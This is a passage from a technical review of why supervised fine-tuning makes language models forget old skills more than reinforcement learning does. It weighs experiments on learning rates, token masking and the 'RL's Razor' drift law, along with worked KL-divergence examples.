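A method that shrinks the largest pushes may look good only because the SFT it is compared with used too high a learning rate. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Joshi and colleagues obtained models with similar gains whose forgetting ranged from negligible to catastrophic, depending mainly on the learning rate. Diao and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and ten epochs for every method. EAFT did better than SFT at that setting, but SFT might have forgotten less at a lower rate. Wu, Zhou and colleagues tried four learning rates, and DFT did better than SFT at all of them, but they measured only mathematics accuracy, not forgetting.

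Wu, Tam and colleagues tested Selective Token Masking more fully, training Llama 3 8B on 374 Python problems at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Without masking, SFT lowered the model's scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7% from their starting values, and even made it 2.2% worse at Python. With masking, the other scores held steady and the Python score rose by 3.2%. But when they lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁷, SFT without masking lowered the other scores by only 1.6% and raised the Python score by 1.3%. Masking still did slightly better, but the remaining difference in Python amounts to about two of the 378 test problems.

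The control experiments also suggest that the original SFT settings were poor. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, SFT reduced scores on other tasks by 38.2%, but ignoring a random quarter of the tokens shrank this drop to 8.6%. The choice of tokens also mattered. Ignoring only those with a probability below 0.001, about 6% of the total, shrank the drop to 2.9%, and ignoring all those below 0.4 eliminated it. Masking also does more than limit the size of the weight change. In a control where dropout and weight decay kept Llama's weight changes about as small as masking did, the model still lost between 3.5% and 11.2% on other tasks.

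At the higher of two learning rates, TALR averaged 50.2% on general tests across three models, compared with 38.1% for SFT, but it scored 1.7 points lower on MedCalc. SFT at the lower rate scored 69.2% on the general tests with nearly the same MedCalc accuracy, so lowering the learning rate helped much more than changing the token weights. At that lower rate, TALR scored 2.5 points higher than SFT on the general tests and 3.3 points lower on MedCalc.

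The most direct challenge to the importance of confident conflicts comes from Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), who compared eleven methods in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on about a million Amharic sentences with English translations, tried several settings of most methods, and reported the best. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

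| Method | Translation score | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| SFT | 71.5 | 38.6 |
| EAFT | 71.6 | 38.9 |
| Masking confident conflicts | 71.0 | 39.9 |
| Selective Token Masking | 65.9 | 39.1 |

SFT lowered scores on general tests by 6.3 points. EAFT recovered 0.3 of those points and masking the conflicts recovered 1.3, so most of the forgetting in this experiment must have had another cause. The model was small and the dataset was large, and conflicts may matter more in the mathematics data that Diao and colleagues used. Scholz and colleagues point out that any method of this kind is limited, because weights computed on translation examples restrict how the model changes on translation prompts but not on other prompts.

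## Does a more distant target cause more forgetting?

Training towards a more distant target often causes more forgetting, but researchers have found many exceptions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., ICLR 2026) makes the strongest claim for this link. It proposes an "empirical forgetting law" in which how much a model forgets depends on its drift KL(π0‖π) on the new task, whatever algorithm caused the drift. If the law holds, developers can estimate forgetting during training without testing any old ability.

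On this account, a distant target causes forgetting by making the model drift further. The account could fail if training stops before a distant target has pulled the model far, or if the model can change its answers on the new task a great deal without affecting anything else.

### Trade-off curves for language models

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They used the same prompts for SFT and RL. The mathematics dataset contained final answers but no worked solutions, so they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept one that reached the right answer. This produced demonstrations for 96% of the problems. They collected chemistry demonstrations from GPT-4o in the same way and took the tool-use data from ToolAlpaca,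 a public dataset. For RL, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty for diverging from the starting model.

For SFT, they varied the learning rate (five values from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵), batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs, giving 80 possible combinations. For RL, they searched a smaller grid, with five learning rates and one or two rounds of updates on each batch of sampled answers. For each method, they discarded models more than two points from the best available trade-off between new and old tasks and fitted a curve to the rest.

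As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores barely moved under RL but fell under SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of old abilities. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost them quickly as they approached their best results. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with higher scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT. There was also a gap between SFT and RL in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and then had to open and close drawers.

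These curves compare the methods at equal accuracy, but they can't show that distance caused the difference in forgetting, because SFT and RL differ in other ways too. The grid also had no SFT learning rate below 10⁻⁵, so the results don't show what lower rates would have done.

Shenfeld and colleagues then plotted forgetting against drift. A quadratic curve fitted to the language-model results accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of drift and accuracy.

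### ParityMNIST

To test the law more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. The task, ParityMNIST, uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network is given an image of a digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different policies can therefore have perfect accuracy, just as a language model can word a correct answer in many ways.

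They first trained a small network on 500 of these images together with 500 images of clothing from FashionMNIST, with an extra input telling the network which task it faced. Each digit's label was a random digit of the correct parity. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. They compared five methods:

- RL with a reward for correct parity
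- RL with the same reward and a penalty for leaving the starting model
- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1
- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits labelled 1 or 5
- SFT with "oracle" labels, drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the starting network

Each method produced about 500 results from 15 learning rates, two schedules, one or two epochs, and checkpoints saved during training. Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against drift, with an R² of 0.96. The two arbitrary labelings led to different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but both sets of results lay on that curve.

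The oracle labels gave the best trade-off, better than RL. In another test, the researchers used a network trained with RL to label the images, then trained a new network on those labels with SFT. The new network matched the RL network's trade-off to within noise, so SFT can forget as little as RL if it has suitable labels. These results are stronger evidence than the language-model curves because the three SFT methods used the same images, loss and network, and differed only in their labels.

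### Two correct targets at different distances

Suppose that for an image of a 6, the starting network π0 gives the label 0 a probability of 0.05, the other even digits 0.85 between them, and the odd digits 0.10. One target that is always correct gives 0 every time. Its divergence from the starting network is

KL(target‖π0) = 1 · ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats

Another removes the odd digits and renormalises the rest, dividing each even digit's probability by 0.90. The label 0 gets 0.056 and the other even digits get 0.944. Every even digit has grown by the same factor, so

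KL(target‖π0) = ln(1/0.90) ≈ 0.105 nats

Both targets have perfect accuracy, but always answering 0 is almost 30 times as far away as the oracle, which is the renormalised target. Reaching the oracle only requires the network to stop giving wrong answers, while always answering 0 also requires it to stop giving the other correct answers.

The empirical law uses the other direction, KL(π0‖π), which would be infinite if a network matched either target exactly, because both targets give the odd digits zero probability. A real network doesn't match its target exactly, so suppose that after fine-tuning, both networks still give the odd digits a total probability of 0.005, and the network trained to answer 0 also gives the other even digits a total of 0.005. Suppose also that the digits within each group keep their old proportions.

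| | Trained to answer 0 | Trained on oracle labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0 | 0.990 | 0.055 |
| Probability of other even digits | 0.005 | 0.940 |
| Probability of odd digits | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Drift KL(π0‖π) | 4.52 | 0.21 |

The ordering is the same here in both directions of the KL divergence. The appendix to *RL's Razor* defines the oracle as the always-correct distribution q that minimises KL(π0‖q), but this is infinite for every such q if π0 ever gives a wrong answer. Renormalising π0 over the correct answers minimises KL(q‖π0), the direction used in the paper's theoretical section. It also minimises the finite part of KL(π0‖q), so the intended labels are probably the same either way.

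In the actual experiment, the labels for the first round of training were random, so a well-trained starting network would have given each even digit a probability of about 0.2. Always answering 0 would then be 1.61 nats (ln 5) from the starting network, answering 0 or 4 at random would be 0.92 nats from it, and the oracle's distance would be close to zero.

### Other possible predictors

Drift might predict forgetting only because every measure of change does. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this by fitting the ParityMNIST results with a range of other measures:

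| Measure of change during fine-tuning | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest stretch in any direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
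| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

Changes in the output probabilities generally predicted forgetting better than changes in the weights. Some networks forgot little despite large weight changes, and others forgot after only small ones. The table is weak evidence for preferring KL(π0‖π) over KL(π‖π0), because the gap between them is small and both results come from fits to a single toy task.

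In language models, Joshi and colleagues also found that neither the loss on the new task nor any of three measures of the size of the weight changes differed noticeably during training between settings that led to catastrophic forgetting and settings that did not. They regard finding a warning sign that needs no old-task data as an open problem. They did not report tracking drift as defined here, so their result doesn't contradict the law.

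*TMS* proposes tracking a different distance, the model's remaining divergence from the demonstrations, estimated from its loss on examples held out of training. Forgetting is supposed to begin when this divergence starts to rise. But in the paper's own run with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, about two thirds of the forgetting happened earlier, while the model was still getting closer to the demonstrations. Over the first 1,000 steps, the held-out loss fell from 1.88 to 0.44, and accuracy on a set of science questions dropped from 66.9% to 52.3%. By step 5,000 the held-out loss had risen to 0.98, but accuracy had fallen only another 7.1 points.

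### Exceptions to the drift law

Chen and colleagues tested the law on two small language models and found that drift and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They estimated drift from 100 examples in each case. The table below includes Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each cell gives the drift, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

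| Starting model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT on a stronger model's answers | RL with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
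| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

RL had the lowest drift and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one that drifted further forgot less in four of the six rows, which is harder to explain.

Comparisons between rows fit the law even less well. Llama drifted by 70.6 on Countdown with RL and forgot nothing, while Qwen drifted by 3.0 on MMLU with Self-SFT and lost 14 points. This comparison may be unfair, because a KL divergence summed over a whole answer grows with the answer's length, which could explain why the Countdown figures are so large. Taking logarithms of the drift first raises the correlation in this table to about 0.62, which is still far too weak for a law. The four reversals within rows are better evidence, because the task and the starting model are the same within each row.

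The Self-SFT results also seem to conflict with the oracle experiment. Self-SFT samples answers from the starting model and discards the wrong ones, which amounts to renormalising π0 over the correct answers. The oracle labels were made the same way, and in ParityMNIST they caused the least forgetting. Yet Llama lost 34.6 points with Self-SFT when the new task was MMLU. One possible reason is that the dataset contained at most five answers per prompt, and the model trained on them twice. Even when a target is close to the starting model, training on a few answers sampled from it can move the model a long way. Llama drifted almost ten times as far on MMLU with Self-SFT as with RL, which is consistent with this explanation.

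Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law in a different setting. They trained assistant models on plain documents, either invented news stories or biomedical texts, and compared several fine-tuning variants. The table shows the correlation between drift on the training documents and forgetting on two old tasks.

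| Starting model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation was calculated from only a handful of trained models, so values around 0.5, positive or negative, could easily be chance. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, which left less for drift to predict. These results neither support nor refute the law.

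Drift is also a single number for each model, but the losses varied widely between skills. After fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 25.4 points lower on hard mathematics problems and slightly higher on a test of reasoning about short stories. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models tended to lose the most in skills they had gained after pretraining. For three of their four models, the correlation between a skill's improvement in that stage and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98.

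Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions, and the RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model even though it had drifted further. But they measured drift on the old tasks instead of the new one, so this is not quite a test of the law. Their RL run also began from the SFT model, so its drift includes any that SFT had already caused. Still, the result shows that a model can change its output probabilities substantially without losing the corresponding abilities.

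### The same demonstrations with different starting models

The same worked solution may be typical for one model and highly unusual for another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions. Qwen3-32B, which is from the same family as Qwen3-14B-Base, wrote all the solutions.

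Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on 10 and improved on 4. The table shows some of these scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 49.6 |
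| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 8.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 23.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 0.0 |

Cheng and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL reinforces every strategy that leads to a correct answer, but SFT reinforces only those in the demonstrations. After enough SFT, the model uses only the best-supported of these strategies on an old prompt, and it fails if none of them suits that prompt. The support for each strategy depends on how similar the old and new prompts are in the model's internal features, so two models can learn different things from identical data. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the teacher's strategies were closer to what Qwen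 already preferred.

Gemma learned less mathematics than Qwen but got worse on more tests, so a larger gain in mathematics can't explain its broader forgetting. But differences other than the match with the teacher could also explain it. Qwen was a base model, while Gemma was a finished assistant that started with higher scores on several tests and so could lose more. On CoQA, the two ended with the same score, so Gemma's loss was far larger only because it started higher. The scores of zero also suggest that some failures were due to the format of the answer. HaluEval questions require a yes or a no, so a model that guessed in that format would get about half of them right.

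These explanations are hard to separate with only two models. A better test would use several teachers for each starting model and check whether the demonstrations that were least probable before training caused the most forgetting.

### Cause, symptom or proxy?

On old prompts, drift and forgetting are connected by a mathematical bound. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance of a correct answer to a given prompt can't fall by more than

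√( KL(π0‖π) / 2 )

where the divergence covers whole answers to that same prompt. If it is 0.02, the fall is at most 10 percentage points. If it is 2, the limit is 100 points and the formula rules nothing out. A large divergence allows forgetting but doesn't require it, because the model may only have changed its wording. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for average reward on an old task.

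Drift on old prompts is therefore close to a description of forgetting, since a model that answers them exactly as before has forgotten nothing. The drift law measures drift on new prompts, which does not by itself bound the loss of old abilities. *RL Forgets!* points out that limiting drift on a new task protects an old one only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

The two-weight model from earlier shows why. Its two solutions give the same probabilities on the new prompt, so they have the same new-task drift, 0.83, even though one preserves the first old skill and the other destroys it. New-task drift can still predict forgetting when training tends to change old and new answers together. This seems to have happened in ParityMNIST, where training steps that caused more drift on the digits also tended to point in directions that made the network worse at recognising clothing.

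If drift on the new task causes forgetting, limiting that drift should reliably reduce forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried a fairly strong penalty for departing from the starting model's output probabilities. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the news stories, its mathematics score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty but only to 36.2% with it, although the model also learned less of the news with the penalty. Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score fell from 85.3% to 68.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and further, to 64.9%, with the penalty. The penalty may have been too weak for Llama, but the results are too inconsistent to show that drift on the new task causes forgetting.

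Simple simulations also give mixed results on whether distance matters. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of an old and a new distribution. It proves that if the two differ at all, the SFT loss on new data alone is lowest when the old one has zero weight. But the mixture has no prompts, so it can't give old answers to old questions and new answers to new ones, as a language model can. In a similar simulation, Chen and colleagues found that RL started to forget as they moved the target further from the model's starting point.

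Drift on the new task is therefore best seen as a proxy for forgetting, because it often rises and falls with the changes on old prompts that constitute forgetting. ParityMNIST shows that a more distant target can cause more forgetting, but the evidence that distance is the main cause in language models is much weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why larger drift on a new task should disrupt old knowledge, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

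Some later work nevertheless treats the law as established. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) explicitly assumes it in a derivation about forgetting. *GFT* (2026) uses drift on the training data to measure forgetting and finds it highest for SFT and lowest for GRPO. It also reports that SFT lowered scores on arithmetic word problems while GRPO largely preserved them. These scores measure forgetting directly, so they would remain valid even if the drift law were wrong.

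## Why does training on the model's own answers forget less?

In most of the experiments so far, RL changed the model less than SFT and caused less forgetting. This is most likely because RL strengthens correct answers that the model already gives, while SFT trains it on answers from another source. Training on the model's own answers can still cause severe forgetting, though, if SFT uses a fixed set of them or if RL is applied to a task that is hard for the starting model.

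### Testing the parts of RL separately

GRPO differs from SFT in three ways. It trains on answers from the current model, and it usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It also multiplies each answer's gradient by an advantage, which is the answer's reward compared with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues tested which of these differences reduces forgetting.

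The experiments used four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 assistants with one to eight billion parameters. Each training run used one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), academic knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Forgetting was measured as the drop in scores on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the advantage by replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE makes the sampled correct answers more probable and does not update on the wrong ones. Each cell below gives the gain, then the drop, in percentage points.

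| Starting model and new task | SFT on a stronger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
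| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Llama's MMLU results are hard to explain by how much each method learned, because GRPO gained more on the training task than SFT and forgot nothing, while SFT lost 38.5 points on MMLU. SFT also hurt ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, Llama won 41.6% of comparisons before training. After training on Countdown, it won 42.0% with RL and 0% with SFT.

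The evidence that REINFORCE forgets less is weaker, because it learned less than GRPO in every row, and often much less. Its small drop for Llama on Countdown means little when it gained only 7.5 points. On IFEval, Qwen lost about half a point for every point it gained with REINFORCE, a worse ratio than SFT's. The best evidence is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and caused no forgetting, so in at least that case the model didn't need GRPO's advantage estimate to avoid forgetting.

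Shenfeld and colleagues asked a related question: does RL forget less because it learns from its own answers, or because it also learns from wrong ones? They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. SimPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the correct one more probable relative to the wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting to GRPO, and SimPO had a similar one to SFT. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which train on the model's own answers, also reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with less drift.

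This is good evidence that RL doesn't need wrong answers to avoid forgetting. It is weaker evidence that wrong answers don't help, because SimPO's wrong answers came from another model. Making an answer less probable has little effect if the model would rarely have given it.

### Does RL forget less because its updates fade?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on seven visual question-answering tasks in succession. By the end, accuracy on the tasks had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its best level with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT but rose to 48.3% with GRPO. These gaps may overstate the difference between the methods, because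 the learning rate for SFT was ten times as high.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of RL's updates, which depends on how much the rewards vary. GRPO calculates the advantage of answer i as

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two out of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt causes no update. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the demonstration even when the model already answers correctly in different words.

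Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both reject this explanation, since REINFORCE forgot little without GRPO's advantage. But the average REINFORCE update also fades. For one-token answers, the average push on the logit of answer v is

π(v) · (R(v) − J)

where R(v) is the answer's reward, 1 or 0, and J is the model's success rate. Adding up the sizes of the pushes on all the logits gives 2J(1 − J), which is exactly twice the variance of the reward. It is largest when the model is right half of the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

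In the earlier example with three correct wordings, the success rate is already 1, so RL has no effect on average, while SFT on wording C produces pushes that add up to 1.90. The REINFORCE experiments therefore show that GRPO's particular advantage formula is unnecessary, but they don't rule out that RL forgets less because its updates fade as the model succeeds.

Lai and colleagues say that their explanation lacks a formal proof and that nobody has yet directly measured how much training on one task interferes with another. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites later work by Zhu and colleagues, who found substantial conflicts between tasks during SFT and fewer during RL.

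Like Chen and colleagues, Lai and colleagues found that the penalty for leaving the starting model was not the main reason RL forgets less. Without it, final accuracy on the seven tasks was 59.5% instead of 60.0%. But training without the penalty was unstable, and they had to restart it several times. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in a picture also fell from 86.6% to 74.2%. The penalty can evidently still matter for some abilities.

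### Why RL tends to find a nearby solution

Many different policies can answer a question correctly, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue mathematically that RL should find one close to the starting model. Their argument begins by sampling answers from a policy p and keeping only the correct ones. Of all the distributions that give only correct answers, the kept answers follow the one closest to p.

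To prove this, let S be the set of correct answers and p(S) their total probability. For a correct answer y, the filtered distribution is p(y|S) = p(y)/p(S). Now take any distribution q that is always correct. Since p(y) = p(S) · p(y|S),

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y|S) ) + ln( 1/p(S) )

The second term is the same for every q. The first is the KL divergence of q from the filtered distribution, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. So the filtered distribution is the closest.

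The second term is also the distance to this closest correct policy, which is large when the model almost never succeeds. It is 0.22 nats for a model that is right 80% of the time and 4.61 nats for one that is right 1% of the time.

Filtering gives a target, and RL then has to move the model towards it. Shenfeld and colleagues show that an average policy-gradient step with 0–1 rewards points in the same direction as an SFT step on the filtered answers. They therefore describe RL as two alternating steps:

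1. Filter the current policy's answers to get a target q.
2. Fit the policy to the target by minimising KL(q‖π).

Under certain assumptions, repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0), out of all those that the model can represent.

Neural networks don't meet these assumptions. The set of possible policies has to form an exponential family, a mathematically simple class that generally doesn't include neural networks, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The fitting step also has to be nearly exact, with errors that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, whereas RL in practice takes only a gradient step or two before sampling again. Two of the assumptions also conflict if read literally, because every policy in the family must give every answer some probability, yet one of them must never give a wrong answer. The theorem can therefore at best describe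 a limit that training approaches.

When the fitting step is not exact, RL can favor one correct answer over another that earns the same reward. For example, suppose a model answers with wording A 60% of the time and wording B 20% of the time, both correct, and is wrong the other 20%. The average RL update raises A's logit by 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 and B's by only 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so A becomes more likely relative to B. The table compares three policies that are each wrong 1% of the time.

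| | A | B | Wrong | Drift KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Nearest policy | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| RL with many small steps | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Almost always B, as after SFT on B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

RL doesn't reach the nearest policy and loses some variety, but it stays much closer to the starting model than SFT on B does. If A and B had started with equal probabilities, RL would have kept them equal. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* proves a similar result for its linear model, where exact RL updates from a symmetric start don't favour any style of correct answer.

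### SFT and RL minimise opposite KL divergences

The cross-entropy loss minimises KL(target‖π). RL with a penalty minimises a divergence in the opposite order. Its objective is to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E[r] is the average reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Define a target policy

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r and substituting gives

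E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · ln Z(x)

The last term doesn't depend on π, so maximising the objective means minimising KL(π‖π*). Chen and colleagues set β to 0.05, which multiplies the weight of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The target π* is then almost the same as the starting model's own answers with the wrong ones removed.

One might expect RL to forget more than SFT because it uses the KL divergence in the opposite order. Minimising KL(target‖π), as SFT does, encourages the policy to cover everything in the target, while KL(π‖target) can be fairly small even if the policy covers only one part of it. Researchers call the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, and a mode-seeking method seems more likely to abandon old abilities.

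Chen and colleagues studied this with a simulation. The target was a probability curve with two peaks. The old peak, at −3, represented existing knowledge and held 75% of the probability. The new peak, at 3.5, represented the new task and held the other 25%. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the model overlapped with each peak.

Chen and colleagues first gave the model only one peak, which began near the old task's peak, so the model had to move it to learn the new task. At a gain of 0.9 on the new task, the drop on the old task was 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with RL, so SFT forgot slightly less, as expected. They then gave the model two peaks, one near the old task's peak and a spare one at 0.5. RL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact. SFT also shifted probability away from the old peak, and its drop was 0.12 at the same gain. Chen and colleagues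 argue that language models are more like the two-peaked model.

Much of this result follows from the choice of training data. The SFT examples came only from the new peak, so the loss is lowest when the old peak has no weight. The examples also fit the spare peak far better than the old one from the start, so every update shifts weight away from the old peak.

The RL model appears to have had an easier objective than the SFT model. The main text describes RL as minimising the divergence from the new peak alone, but the appendix gives the whole two-peaked curve as the target. If the target had been the new peak alone, RL training would also have pushed the model strongly away from the old one, so the reported outcome makes sense only if the target included both peaks. A fairer comparison would train SFT on samples from the whole curve, since its loss would then also be lowest when the model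 keeps both peaks.

SFT also needed a learning rate 15 times as high as RL's to reach the required gain, and at RL's rate it failed to learn the new peak. The simulation illustrates how RL can add a skill without disturbing an old one, but it is weak evidence that the order of the KL divergence explains forgetting in language models.

### Why Self-SFT still forgets

Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT with MMLU as the new task, although by the filtering argument Self-SFT should cause little forgetting. The argument assumes an unlimited supply of answers, but Self-SFT trained the model twice on the same few answers per prompt.

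Iterative SFT avoids this repetition by having the current model write new answers at the start of each epoch. Chen and colleagues tried it with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU. It was at least as accurate as SFT on a stronger model's answers and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. The first round of Iterative SFT is essentially the first epoch of Self-SFT, so most of the extra damage from Self-SFT probably comes from training on the same answers again. But the experiment didn't include Llama, which had the largest loss.

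The gradient helps explain why fresh answers matter. For one-token answers, the average pushes from fresh correct samples add up to 2(1 − J), which approaches zero as the success rate J approaches 1. With a single fixed answer d, they add up to 2(1 − π(d)), so training keeps changing even a model that is always right, until it gives only that answer. Fresh answers stop training from pushing the model repeatedly towards the same few samples, though they don't pull it back towards its starting point.

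*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also reports an advantage for fresh answers. The goal was to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. When SFT used new answers from the current model throughout training, the reasoning quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. A version that trained on a fixed dataset for an epoch at a time, over seven rounds, shortened the reasoning only modestly and performed substantially worse. This result concerns the skill being trained, so it is only indirect evidence about forgetting other skills.

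Training on another model's answers can also limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers from a GRPO run, and the resulting model learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. The answers were off-policy for the new model, but they came from successive policies that had gradually moved away from the same starting point. This fits the ParityMNIST result in which a network trained on an RL network's labels forgot as little as the RL network did.

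### Own answers with an outside teacher

RL changes both the source of the answers and the training target. Distillation can vary the source alone. The student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every next token, on text that either model can write.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, used 8-billion-parameter teachers to train Llama 3.2 1B students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They varied whether the training text came from the teacher or the student, the direction of the KL divergence between the two models, and the learning rate. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whatever the text's source or the direction of the divergence. In a more detailed series of arithmetic runs,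 students trained on the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less than those trained on their own.

This is strong evidence that training on a model's own text does not in itself prevent forgetting. It also counts against the idea that the order of the KL divergence explains the difference. But it doesn't refute the filtering argument, because both kinds of student were learning to imitate an outside teacher, whereas in RL the target is a filtered version of the model's own answers.

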